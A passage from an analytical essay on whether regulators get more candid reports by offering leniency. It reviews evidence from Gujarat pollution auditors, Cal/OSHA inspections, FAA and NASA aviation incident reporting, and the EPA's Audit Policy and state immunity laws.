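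A further difficulty is that nearly four-fifths of the audits were self-audits, so the number of recorded violations depended on candour as well as compliance. If the letter frightened some firms into obeying the rules and others into admitting that they hadn't, the two effects could have cancelled out.

The same difficulty affects Telle's most encouraging result. Officials found violations in 26 percent of firms audited the year before and in 41 percent of firms that weren't, a difference of 15 points with a standard error of 4. The difference was larger after an on-site visit (28 points) than after a self-audit (12 points). Telle interprets this as better compliance, which is plausible because firms learn from an audit what the rules are and what to fix. But a firm that has received a warning letter has also learned which answers led to it. When Telle adjusted for the type of the later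 audit, the difference fell only to 13 points, but this adjustment can't show whether the firms that filled in their own forms had become more compliant or less honest. Comparing only firms whose later audit was an on-site visit would give a better answer. The published version of the study, Telle (2013), reports the same three findings.

With one change, the agency could have used this design to test the effect of punishment on candour. It could have promised a random half of the self-auditing firms that it wouldn't act against anything they disclosed, then compared the violations each half reported. It could also have inspected a random sample from each half to see whether the promise changed how many violations firms committed.

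### Auditors the polluter can't choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants must submit an annual environmental audit to the state pollution board. Each plant normally chooses and pays a private auditor, who visits three times a year to measure its emissions. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the board on all 473 eligible plants, mostly textile factories, in two industrial regions.

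About half of the plants kept the existing audit system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers checked its reliability by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of these plants. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

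Some auditors had probably taken no measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Plants could also look for an auditor who would report favourably, so auditors gained business by being lenient.

For the other half of the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
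- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- The engineers checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, with a standard error of 3.9 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when working under the new rules, so the change did not come from hiring more honest people.

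The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time and something else could have changed then.

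The board did not promise the plants any leniency, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. If enforcement made truthful reporting impossible, the new system should have failed, or more plants should have stopped submitting audits. In the second year, 70 percent of plants under the new rules submitted an audit, compared with 64 percent of the others. Neither this difference nor a small one in the opposite direction the year before was statistically significant.

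Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Duflo and colleagues compared only plants that were not in a separate experiment with extra inspections. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction fell to 0.14 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.07. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

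This experiment concerns the honesty of auditors, and the plants may have been no more candid than before. It shows that a regulator can keep its penalties and still get more accurate reports if it can pay someone outside the firm to collect the information. Outsiders can collect some information more easily than others, since they can measure smoke from a chimney in a day but would struggle to find a design flaw known only to the firm's engineers.

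### Fewer injuries or fewer claims in California

California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, inspects some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not receive one. According to a US Department of Labor summary, the study compared how injuries changed over time in the two groups, so a lasting difference in danger between the groups would not by itself explain the result.

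HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs* reports that injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that workers' compensation costs were 26 percent lower at the inspected workplaces. The cost figure is probably less precise, because a few very expensive injuries can greatly affect the total.

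An inspection could reduce recorded injuries without making anyone safer if employers responded by discouraging workers from reporting them. This is less likely in the study by Levine and colleagues because they counted injuries from workers' compensation records, and injured workers have a financial reason to claim whatever their employer would prefer. Some employers may still press workers not to claim.

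The size of the fall in costs is also hard to explain by concealment alone, because the injuries that are easiest to hide are presumably minor ones, which cost little. Suppose a group of workplaces has 90 minor injuries that cost 1 unit each and 10 serious ones that cost 50 each. If employers hide nine of the minor injuries, recorded injuries fall by 9 percent but total costs fall by less than 2 percent. In California, costs fell by much more than the number of injuries, so the average recorded injury became about 18 percent cheaper. Employers could have produced this pattern by hiding serious injuries, but that would be difficult when workers need hospital treatment and lose months of pay, so a real improvement in safety is the more likely explanation.

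The inspected employers had just experienced enforcement directly, and there is little sign that they responded by hiding injuries from the compensation system. But an employer could pay every compensation claim and still leave injuries out of the records that safety inspectors read, and the claims data alone would not reveal the omission.

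## Reports before and after legal protection changed: aviation and hospitals

Several times, US aviation regulators have promised not to punish people who report dangerous incidents, and later changed or withdrawn the promise. Each change applied to everyone at once, so researchers can compare reports from before and after the change but can't compare protected people with unprotected ones. Most of those reporting were individuals, mainly pilots and air traffic controllers, so researchers can learn little from these cases about whether a company would search for its own violations.

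### Immunity for near collisions

In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made US air safety rules, began asking pilots to report near collisions. It promised to keep their names confidential and not to use their reports against them, but officials could still punish pilots for violations discovered through other sources. In *Voluntary Pilot Report of Near Mid-Air ("Near-Miss") Collision* (1959), the FAA ended the programme, partly because the Board thought further reports would only repeat existing data.

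The FAA continued to collect voluntary reports, but by the late 1960s it believed that many people stayed silent because they feared enforcement. Some of the reports it received also lacked useful information. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the agency therefore offered immunity for a year. If anyone reported a near collision, the FAA would take no action against anyone involved, including pilots and controllers, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. It would also keep the report from the public if the sender asked in writing.

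The FAA (1969) received 2,230 reports about incidents in 1968: 938 from private and business pilots, 732 from airline pilots, 555 from military pilots and 5 from controllers. About half concerned hazardous encounters. In the others, the aircraft were more than 500 feet apart, sometimes many miles. The investigators believed that at least four times as many hazardous encounters occurred as were reported. If so, the reporting rate was at most 25 percent, even with full immunity.

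Pilots' own deviations, such as flying at the wrong altitude, played a part in only 12 percent of the hazardous encounters. Most reporters may therefore have had little to admit, although a pilot who has narrowly missed another aircraft can't be sure that an investigator won't find them at fault.

The FAA also publicized reporting and made it easier when it introduced immunity. It appealed to everyone in aviation to take part in the study and issued a form that pilots could mail for free. Controllers stopped asking pilots who mentioned a close encounter whether they intended to file an official report, a question that may have prompted some pilots to report and discouraged others. We therefore can't tell from the 1968 total how many reports immunity produced.

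In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), the FAA called reporting under the policy successful and extended the policy for a year. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended immunity to the end of 1971 so the agency could measure the effect of new air traffic procedures. The FAA then let the immunity lapse. According to the agency's official chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007), later data had confirmed the findings from 1968 and the FAA saw no need to continue.

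Reports then fell by 86 percent. *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* gives an average of 1,620 reported near misses a year under immunity and 231 in 1972. Near collisions are very unlikely to have become that much rarer in a single year, so most of the fall almost certainly came from changes in reporting or record-keeping.

But the reporting procedure also changed when immunity ended. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA cancelled the special form and told pilots to report by radio, by telephone or to a local office. It also promised that its response to reports would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature", so pilots still had an assurance against discipline, though no longer a guarantee.

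Reports probably began to fall while immunity was still in force. If the average of 1,620 covers all four years, then reports averaged about 1,420 a year in the three years after 1968, 36 percent below the 1968 total. Pilots had the same legal protection throughout, so some may have lost interest after the first year.

### A jump caused by paperwork

The same FAA statistics later rose sharply without any change in pilots' legal protection. Moore (1987) explains in *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, that before 1985 a near collision entered the FAA's database only after an inspector had investigated it. In 1981 the government fired three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike. The FAA then repeatedly cited a falling number of near collisions as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before.

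The Aviation Consumer Action Project, a consumer group, obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that a significant number had never reached the database. The FAA later acknowledged that near collisions had been rising since the strike. Its spokesman denied a cover-up, telling the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the agency merely had "a paper-work and accounting problem".

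From January 1985, regional offices had to send every preliminary report to Washington, where staff logged it on arrival. The FAA also corrected its earlier counts of near collisions, from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. In 1985 pilots and crew reported 758 near collisions, which was 154 percent more than the original 1984 figure but only 29 percent more than the corrected one.

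Even the smaller increase may not mean that flying had become more dangerous, because air traffic was growing and the FAA had put more emphasis on reporting. The FAA says that figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Newspaper readers had no way of knowing this. In April 1985 *The Nation* (1985), a Los Angeles Times news column, reported that near collisions had "jumped sharply" in the first three months of the year, which were also the first three under the new procedure.

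Lost paperwork could also explain part of the fall in 1972. A special study group analysed every report that arrived in 1968, but the figure for 1972 may include only the reports that inspectors investigated. The original count for 1984 missed about half of the reports. The table shows how much of the fall would remain if the 1972 count also missed about half, and if pilots had also stopped reporting encounters that posed no hazard.

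| Assumption | Reports a year under immunity | Reports in 1972 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published figures are comparable | 1,620 | 231 | 86% |
| The FAA recorded only half of the reports in 1972 | 1,620 | 462 | 71% |
| In addition, half of the earlier reports were about harmless encounters, and pilots stopped sending these | 810 | 462 | 43% |

These are rough assumptions, but a large fall remains even in the last row. The end of immunity probably caused some of it. The figures can't separate that effect from the effects of the loss of the form and the end of the study.

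A count of near collisions also depends on what pilots consider near. According to Moore, the FAA accepted any report from a pilot who believed a near collision had occurred, whatever the actual distance. *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), a report by the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, gives this subjectivity as one reason such counts are of limited use as a measure of safety.

### Reporting to NASA instead of the FAA

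In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Investigators found that six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same air traffic instruction and barely missed the mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, that airline had quickly warned its own crews, but other airlines never heard about it.

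The FAA responded in the spring of 1975 with a reporting programme for all kinds of aviation incidents. If an incident was reported promptly, the FAA promised not to discipline the person who reported it or anyone else involved, unless there was a crime, an accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. The programme attracted few reports. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, blames misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforces the rules. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, adds that many people in aviation thought the FAA had manipulated or omitted data in the near-collision study.

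The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and Reynard later became its director. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun says that reporting increased roughly tenfold when NASA took over.

Eisenbraun treats this increase as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical. But the FAA's unsuccessful 1975 programme had already offered a similar waiver. The main difference in 1976 was that someone other than the FAA received the reports, so the increase is better evidence that people are more open with a body that can't punish them. Eisenbraun makes the same argument for immunity about the near-collision study, and says that its immunity ended after about a year. The FAA's own circulars show that it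 lasted four years.

The handling of each report makes it difficult for the FAA to learn who sent it:

1. The reporter fills in a form with a detachable strip for the name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check the report for crimes and accidents, which they pass on to the responsible authorities with the reporter's name. They don't check whether the reporter broke aviation rules.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter for more detail, as happened with about 16 percent of reports in the late 1970s.
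4. The analyst removes the strip and sends it back to the reporter as proof of filing.
5. The staff delete other identifying details before they add the report to the database.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. *Use immunity* means the FAA can't use the report itself against anyone. *Transactional immunity* means the FAA won't punish the reporter for the incident, even if it learns of the violation another way. He believes a reporting system could conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity is essential.

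Controllers' behaviour fits his view. The FAA was both their regulator and their employer. In 1968 it promised them the same immunity as pilots, but they sent only 5 of the 2,230 reports. By the late 1970s, they had sent 44.5 percent of the first 14,000 or so reports to NASA. The schemes also differed in scope, since the 1968 form asked mainly about the reporter's own aircraft, while NASA accepted reports about many other hazards. Still, controllers had the FAA's promise both times, and they reported in large numbers only when their names went to NASA instead of the FAA.

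Other things besides NASA's involvement changed in 1976. Organisations representing pilots, controllers and aircraft owners had mostly opposed the FAA's earlier programme, but they agreed to recommend the new one to their members. In return, NASA left airline names and aircraft makes out of its database. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* credits much of the system's success to an industry-wide advisory committee, whose members promoted the system to their unions. NASA also gave people a reason to report again by acknowledging every report and telling them what it had learned. A regulator that handed its reporting system to an outside body without these efforts might see a much smaller increase in reports.

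### Narrower immunity after 1979

At first, one report to NASA protected everyone involved in an incident. When the FAA investigated a possible violation, it had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported the incident. If someone had reported it in time, the FAA dropped the case unless an exception applied.

In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending this waiver. He thought reporters would need no further protection because NASA would still keep their names confidential. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had kept it from pursuing another 116. He also complained that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond considered this an abuse, but it also encouraged pilots to report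 the mistakes the system was meant to collect.

John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the first claim. He wrote that in about 28 percent of the halted cases, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within 45 days. In another 40 percent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

Defenders of the waiver also pointed out that it rarely interfered with enforcement. The managers of NASA's system looked at about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found that someone had reported the incident in only 175 cases, or about 5 percent. This is unusual evidence about candour because the FAA, not the reporters, supplied the list of incidents. Hardly any of the people involved filed a report, even though doing so had almost no downside and would have protected most of them. Those who didn't may not have known about the system or realised that they had broken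 a rule, and reporters had only five days to file. The figure doesn't measure how many would have reported without the waiver, but it shows that even generous protection can leave most violations unreported.

The two sides also disagreed about how many reports the FAA would lose. Only about 3 percent of reports concerned possible violations, so removing immunity would have had little effect on the total if it mattered only to those reporters. Eisenbraun objects that many people can't tell whether they have broken a rule and might stay silent to be safe. Bond replied that observers or other third parties, who did not need immunity themselves, had reported six out of ten incidents involving human error. Controllers' representatives feared that these third parties would hesitate to report if their colleagues could suffer for it.

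Under pressure from Congress and the industry, Bond accepted a compromise, which took effect in July 1979.

| | Before July 1979 | After July 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains protection from a report | Everyone involved | Only the person who files it |
| Who must find out or prove that a report exists | The FAA, by asking NASA | The person claiming protection |
| Effect of an earlier violation | None | Loss of protection |
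| What the FAA does when protection applies | Drops the case | May record a violation, but imposes no fine or suspension |

The FAA later limited the rule on earlier violations to those from the previous five years. According to Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy*, a person can now use the immunity once every five years, and only if the violation was inadvertent and the person reports it within 10 days.

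Reporting grew after the change instead of collapsing as it had in 1972. Before the change, NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year, and it had about 17,000 in total by 1979. Reynard puts the total at more than 297,000 after nineteen years, which implies an average of about 17,500 a year after the change. By 1997 the system was receiving 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997).

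These totals could hide a temporary fall in 1979 or 1980. The new rules could also have increased the number of reports without increasing the number of incidents reported. Suppose two pilots and a controller were involved in the same mistake. Before July 1979, a single report protected all three. Afterwards, each of them had to file a separate report, so NASA could have received three reports about one incident. Eisenbraun predicted this effect but noted that people with an earlier violation might offset it, because they had lost their protection and had less reason to report.

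The content of the reports is more informative. In 1979 a NASA official told Congress that 70 percent of reports contained information about human error, and that people often revealed mistakes they wouldn't tell anyone else about. Reynard puts the share at more than 70 percent for the first nineteen years, and nearly all of those reports arrived after the change. If narrower immunity had made people conceal their mistakes, the share should have fallen. Both figures come from officials of the agency that ran the system, and neither shows how serious the errors were, but they give no sign that people filing reports became less frank.

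When the FAA narrowed transactional immunity in 1979, it also strengthened use immunity by writing into its regulations that it wouldn't use reports to NASA in enforcement, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Reporters therefore faced a greater risk of punishment for incidents that the FAA discovered by itself, but they had a firmer guarantee that their own reports wouldn't lead to punishment. The number of reports kept growing under these rules, which suggests that people care a great deal about whether reporting will get them into trouble, and less about whether it will get them out of trouble they are already in.

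The FAA acknowledges that people who have broken a rule may file a report to reduce their culpability, though it says this is becoming the exception as more people gain confidence in the system. They have a reason to admit the violation, but because the waiver covers only inadvertent violations, they may describe it as more innocent than it was. NASA would seldom find out, because it doesn't investigate most reports.

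### Employers, hospitals and private claims

Aviation Safety Action Programs, reporting schemes for airline employees, lapsed at several US airlines between about 2006 and 2008. The lapses are evidence about enforcement only if employees had come to fear the regulator, the FAA. An airline may discipline a pilot for a mistake that the FAA has forgiven, and if the dispute behind the lapses was about such discipline, a more lenient regulator couldn't have resolved it.

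Denmark put confidential, non-punitive reporting into law, first for aviation in 2001 and then for patient safety in 2004. A rise in reports after these laws wouldn't by itself show that the legal protection caused it. A convincing test would compare reports with hospital records or radar data before and after the law, or compare places that introduced a reporting system with protection from punishment to places that introduced the same system without it.

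Hospital doctors may fear lawsuits from patients more than any regulator. The University of Michigan's programme for disclosing medical errors, which Kachalia and others studied in 2010, concerns patients' claims for compensation rather than regulatory fines, so it bears on K, the other costs of disclosure in the earlier model. If a hospital faces fewer or cheaper claims after it starts admitting errors, K is smaller than its lawyers feared, and disclosure may be worthwhile even without leniency from a regulator. But a fall in claims wouldn't show that staff had become more candid, since patients might also sue less if they suffered fewer injuries or if the law made suing harder.

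## Statistical studies of environmental self-disclosure

Most of the evidence from aviation and hospitals concerns individuals who report mistakes. The largest dataset on companies comes from the Audit Policy, under which the EPA has offered lower penalties since 1995 to firms that find, report and fix their own violations. The 2007 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, by Toffel and Short, counts nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Researchers have compared companies and facilities that disclosed with others, and states that protect self-auditing firms with states that don't. In most of these studies, firms that face more inspections disclose more. Some evidence also suggests that immunity encourages disclosure, so the threat of getting caught and the punishment of what a firm discloses seem to have opposite effects.

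### The terms of the Audit Policy

An EPA penalty has two parts. One takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule, such as the money it saved by not buying a filter. The other, the gravity component, punishes the violation itself. A firm that meets all the EPA's conditions pays none of the gravity component but still owes the first part. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, gives the example of a plant that neglects to sample a waste stream for several months. If it discloses this, it pays only what it saved by not sampling.

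The EPA waives the whole gravity component if the case meets nine conditions:

- The firm found the violation through an environmental audit or a similar systematic programme.
- No law, permit or settlement required the search that uncovered it.
- The firm disclosed it within 21 days of finding it (10 days before 2000).
- The firm came forward before the authorities announced an inspection or investigation and before anyone gave notice of a lawsuit.
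- The firm fixed the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems prevented this, and repaired any harm.
- The firm worked out why the violation happened and took steps to prevent another.
- The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or at the parent company's other facilities in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and did not breach an earlier order or settlement.
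- The firm cooperates and provides every document the EPA requests.

The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a facility that acts in good faith, if no actual harm has occurred. It has tailored terms for companies that have just acquired a plant with existing violations, and a separate policy for businesses with 100 or fewer employees.

Industry critics thought the offer was too weak. As *Big Field, Small Potatoes* explains, the policy is only a guideline for EPA staff, so it gives a firm no enforceable promise of a lower fine. A firm must also take whatever steps the EPA thinks necessary to prevent a recurrence, and it may not know in advance how much they will cost.

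State immunity laws can offer more because they put the promise into a statute, and some cover the whole penalty. Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, explain that an audit privilege applies in administrative and civil proceedings, and sometimes in criminal ones. It doesn't cover information in other legally required reports, and a firm typically loses it by failing to correct the violation diligently. The Audit Policy includes no privilege, and a firm that wants the penalty discount has to hand over its documents. The EPA threatened to revoke the regulatory authority of states that adopted the broader laws.

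### What firms disclosed

The EPA presented the number of disclosures as evidence of success. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But many of these violations were minor. In 1998 an EPA newsletter highlighted 600 violations at 314 facilities. Of these violations, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The agency then settled another 1,300 violations with ten other telecommunications companies, and most of these were also failures to file reports.

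In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 self-disclosed cases under the EPA's Audit Policy from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with more than 18,000 ordinary EPA cases from the same years. Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations, but only 17 percent of those the EPA found itself.

A missing report can be serious, for example if firefighters don't know that a building contains dangerous chemicals. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. These fines suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious as well as different in kind.

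The way the EPA counts violations may exaggerate the contrast. The Audit Policy cases contained about 25 violations each, while the ordinary administrative cases contained little more than one. GTE and the ten other telecommunications companies together had about 1,800 reporting and similar violations. If the Audit Policy data include all of these, the telecommunications industry accounted for more than half of the disclosed violations.

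However, the criminologist Paul Stretesky found the same tendency when he compared 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught breaking federal environmental law. Companies were more likely to use the policy for violations of reporting requirements than for more serious violations of emission limits or permits. A few very large disclosures are unlikely to explain this result, because Stretesky compared companies rather than individual violations.

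The terms of the policy encourage firms to disclose this kind of violation. Suppose a firm has two violations, each of which would bring a penalty of 100 if the EPA found it. One is a missing report, which saved the firm 2, and the other is a missing filter, which saved it 60. The rest of each penalty, 98 for the report and 40 for the filter, is the gravity component. If the EPA waives all of that component for violations the firm discloses, the firm pays only 2 for the report and 60 for the filter. Leaving other costs aside, it gains by disclosing the missing report if its chance of getting caught is above 2 percent, but it gains by disclosing the missing filter only if that chance is above 60 percent. The EPA still collects the savings so that firms can't profit by breaking a rule on purpose and then confessing, but this makes the discount smallest for the violations that save firms the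 most money.

Because the policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm, the small number of serious disclosures doesn't prove that firms hid many serious violations.

The EPA may also have learned things from the disclosures that it would not have learned from inspections, since an inspector is unlikely to visit hundreds of telephone switching stations to check their batteries. But thousands of reports about missing paperwork offer little reassurance to a regulator that mainly wants to hear about dangerous emissions.

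### Inspections and the decision to disclose

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, analyzed comprehensive data on the Audit Policy and found that a facility was more likely to disclose a violation if it had recently experienced one of several kinds of enforcement. If fear of enforcement generally made firms silent, these facilities should have disclosed less. An earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*, lists three kinds of enforcement: an inspection, an enforcement action, and an EPA initiative that subjected a narrow group of facilities to extra scrutiny. Larger facilities also disclosed more often.

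Stafford found a similar pattern among facilities that handle hazardous waste. Those that inspectors visited frequently were more likely to disclose than those unlikely to be inspected. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* also describes a 2005 study in which Stretesky and Gabriel compared companies that had disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, with companies whose violations regulators had uncovered. Companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to have disclosed.

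According to the same draft, Helland (1998) and Laplante and Rilstone (1996) found that recently inspected firms were more likely to comply with rules requiring them to report their pollution or violations. This is better evidence about whether firms report than about whether they tell the truth, because a firm can comply with such a rule by submitting inaccurate reports.

All of these results fit Kaplow and Shavell's model. A recent inspection probably makes a manager think another is likely, which raises the expected penalty for keeping quiet. But inspections could be associated with more disclosures for other reasons.

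Heavily inspected facilities may have more violations to disclose, and researchers can control for this in a regression only if they have a good measure of how many violations each facility committed. Inspections may also teach managers which rules apply to them and so help them recognise violations they would previously have missed.

Extra scrutiny often came with an invitation to disclose. For example, before the EPA and the states began to inspect small steel mills more often, the EPA wrote to the mills encouraging them to use its Audit Policy. In many of these programmes, the agency told firms that they were more likely to be inspected if they didn't audit themselves and disclose what they found. Some managers may have first learned of the policy from such a letter. If facilities that received one disclosed more, the threat of inspection may have been only part of the reason.

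The prospect of inspections may also give companies a reason to search more carefully for violations. Khanna and Diah (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied facilities belonging to a sample of large American companies in the S&P 500. A facility was more likely to carry out an environmental audit if its parent company had been inspected or faced a greater threat of liability under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. This is some evidence against the idea that the threat of punishment makes large companies avoid looking for violations.

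### Why Stretesky found no effect

By contrast, Stretesky found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. He compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that the EPA had caught. The finding implied that regulators could do little to encourage use of the policy.

The main reason may be his choice of comparison group. The EPA finds many violations through inspections, so the companies it catches have probably been inspected more often than other violators. Comparing disclosers with companies the EPA caught could therefore show no difference in inspections even if inspections encourage disclosure.

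Suppose 10,000 companies are in violation, and half of them were recently inspected. Inspections double the share that disclose, from 2 to 4 percent. But the EPA tends to return to the same companies, so it also catches 8 percent of the recently inspected companies and only 4 percent of the others.

| Group | Recently inspected | Not recently inspected | Share recently inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
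| All companies in violation | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Companies that disclose | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Companies that the EPA catches | 400 | 200 | 67% |

A researcher who compares the last two rows will wrongly conclude that inspections make no difference, even though they doubled the rate of disclosure. Comparing disclosers with all companies in violation would show the effect, but nobody has a list of those companies.

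This can't be the whole explanation, because Stretesky and Gabriel also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, and they did find an effect. They looked only at air pollution, and measured how often regulators inspected an industry or region. The later study covered violations of all federal environmental laws. If inspections affect disclosure in some programmes but not others, combining the programmes could hide the effect.

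Short and Toffel also studied facilities, while Stretesky studied companies. If inspectors visit 3 of a company's 200 plants, the managers of those plants may become more willing to disclose while the managers of the other 197 behave as before. A company-wide measure could miss this. Stretesky's disclosures also came from only two years, so a few large groups of cases, such as those from an industry-wide settlement, could have had a big influence on the results.

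On balance, closer inspection probably encourages disclosure under the Audit Policy, though it is unclear by how much. Even if Stretesky is right, his result doesn't support the industry complaint, which implies that inspections reduce disclosure. He found only that they did not increase it.

If inspections do encourage disclosure, self-policing saves regulators less work than the theory suggests. Toffel and Short argue in the 2007 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that regulators have to spend substantial resources on enforcement to persuade firms to report themselves.

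### What disclosers gained

A firm that discloses may also hope for fewer inspections afterwards. The EPA has been careful not to promise this. When companies asked in the 1980s for fewer inspections in return for self-auditing, the agency replied that such a commitment would face many legal and policy obstacles. It later said that it might give a lower inspection priority to a facility known to audit itself, but that the agency would still make the decision.

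Facilities that disclosed violations received fewer inspections. Stafford found this for hazardous waste, and *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found it for the Clean Air Act. Fewer inspections could be worth more to a firm than the discount on the fine, since inspections take up staff time and may uncover other violations.

The two studies disagree about which facilities benefited most. In Stafford's data, facilities with poor compliance records benefited more than those with good records. In the 2008 draft of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer inspections for facilities with clean records, but none for those with more problematic records.

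Either result is plausible. Stafford builds on a model in which regulators divide facilities into a good group and a target group, and inspect the target group more often. Suppose inspectors visit 50 percent of the target group each year and 10 percent of the good group. A facility that moves from the target group to the good group by disclosing a violation avoids four-fifths of its inspections, while a facility already in the good group has little to gain from disclosing.

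Toffel and Short point out that a disclosure is ambiguous, because the firm is both admitting a violation and cooperating. Whether a regulator sees cooperation or another violation may depend on how much it already trusts the firm. Inspectors in the two programmes may also have treated disclosures differently. The reward for disclosing is therefore uncertain as well as unofficial.

Fewer inspections after disclosure are a problem if firms disclose minor violations to distract the EPA from worse ones, as Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected. Stafford also thinks facilities may disclose strategically. A telephone company that failed to report its batteries probably has little else to hide, but a chemical plant might disclose a paperwork violation to avoid inspections for a year.

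Toffel and Short examined what facilities did after disclosing violations. In the version they published in 2011, firms that had disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their regulatory compliance and environmental performance. Toffel and Short concluded that these firms had deserved the lighter scrutiny they received.

Better compliance records are weak evidence on their own, because inspectors can't record violations at plants they don't visit. If inspectors find a violation on one visit in five, cutting their visits from ten to five halves recorded violations from two to one, even if the plant doesn't change. Environmental performance is a better measure. In their 2008 draft, Toffel and Short found that disclosing facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. As with inspections, though, they found this improvement only among facilities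 that already had clean records.

Data from 178 chemical facilities are less encouraging. After facilities used the Audit Policy, their toxic emissions followed about the same trend as those of facilities that didn't use it. Formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of lower emissions. The policy may have helped well-run plants in many industries improve a little without making much difference in the chemical industry, one of the dirtiest.

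It is also hard to know whether disclosing and auditing caused any improvement. A company may disclose its violations because a new manager has decided to take environmental law seriously, in which case emissions would have fallen anyway. This matters less to a regulator choosing which plants to inspect, because a disclosure can be a useful sign of a well-run plant even if it doesn't improve the plant.

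### State laws on immunity and privilege

Because states adopted different laws at different times, researchers can test whether immunity or privilege changed firms' behavior more, and so whether firms mainly feared fines or the exposure of their documents.

In the published version of their study, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for them. The earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, reports only "some evidence" that state immunity laws had this effect and no evidence that privilege did. Guerrero and Innes mention a 2006 study by Stafford that found state self-policing laws generally increased disclosure.

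This suggests that firms worried more about the penalty than about the documents. But the two kinds of law are hard to separate. According to an August 2001 EPA list reproduced in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, 20 states had both immunity and privilege, five had only privilege, and one, Rhode Island, had only immunity. The estimated effects therefore depend heavily on a few states, which may differ from the rest in other ways.

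Researchers also have to decide how to classify each law. The EPA lists South Dakota among the states with both privilege and immunity, while Grayson and Riewer said in 1997 that it had no privilege. Guerrero and Innes count two states with immunity but no privilege, rather than one. Because so few states have only one kind of protection, reclassifying a single state could change the result.

The federal data may also understate how much disclosure the state immunity laws encouraged. The Audit Policy covers disclosures to the federal EPA, but a firm in a state with an immunity law might disclose to the state's own agency instead.

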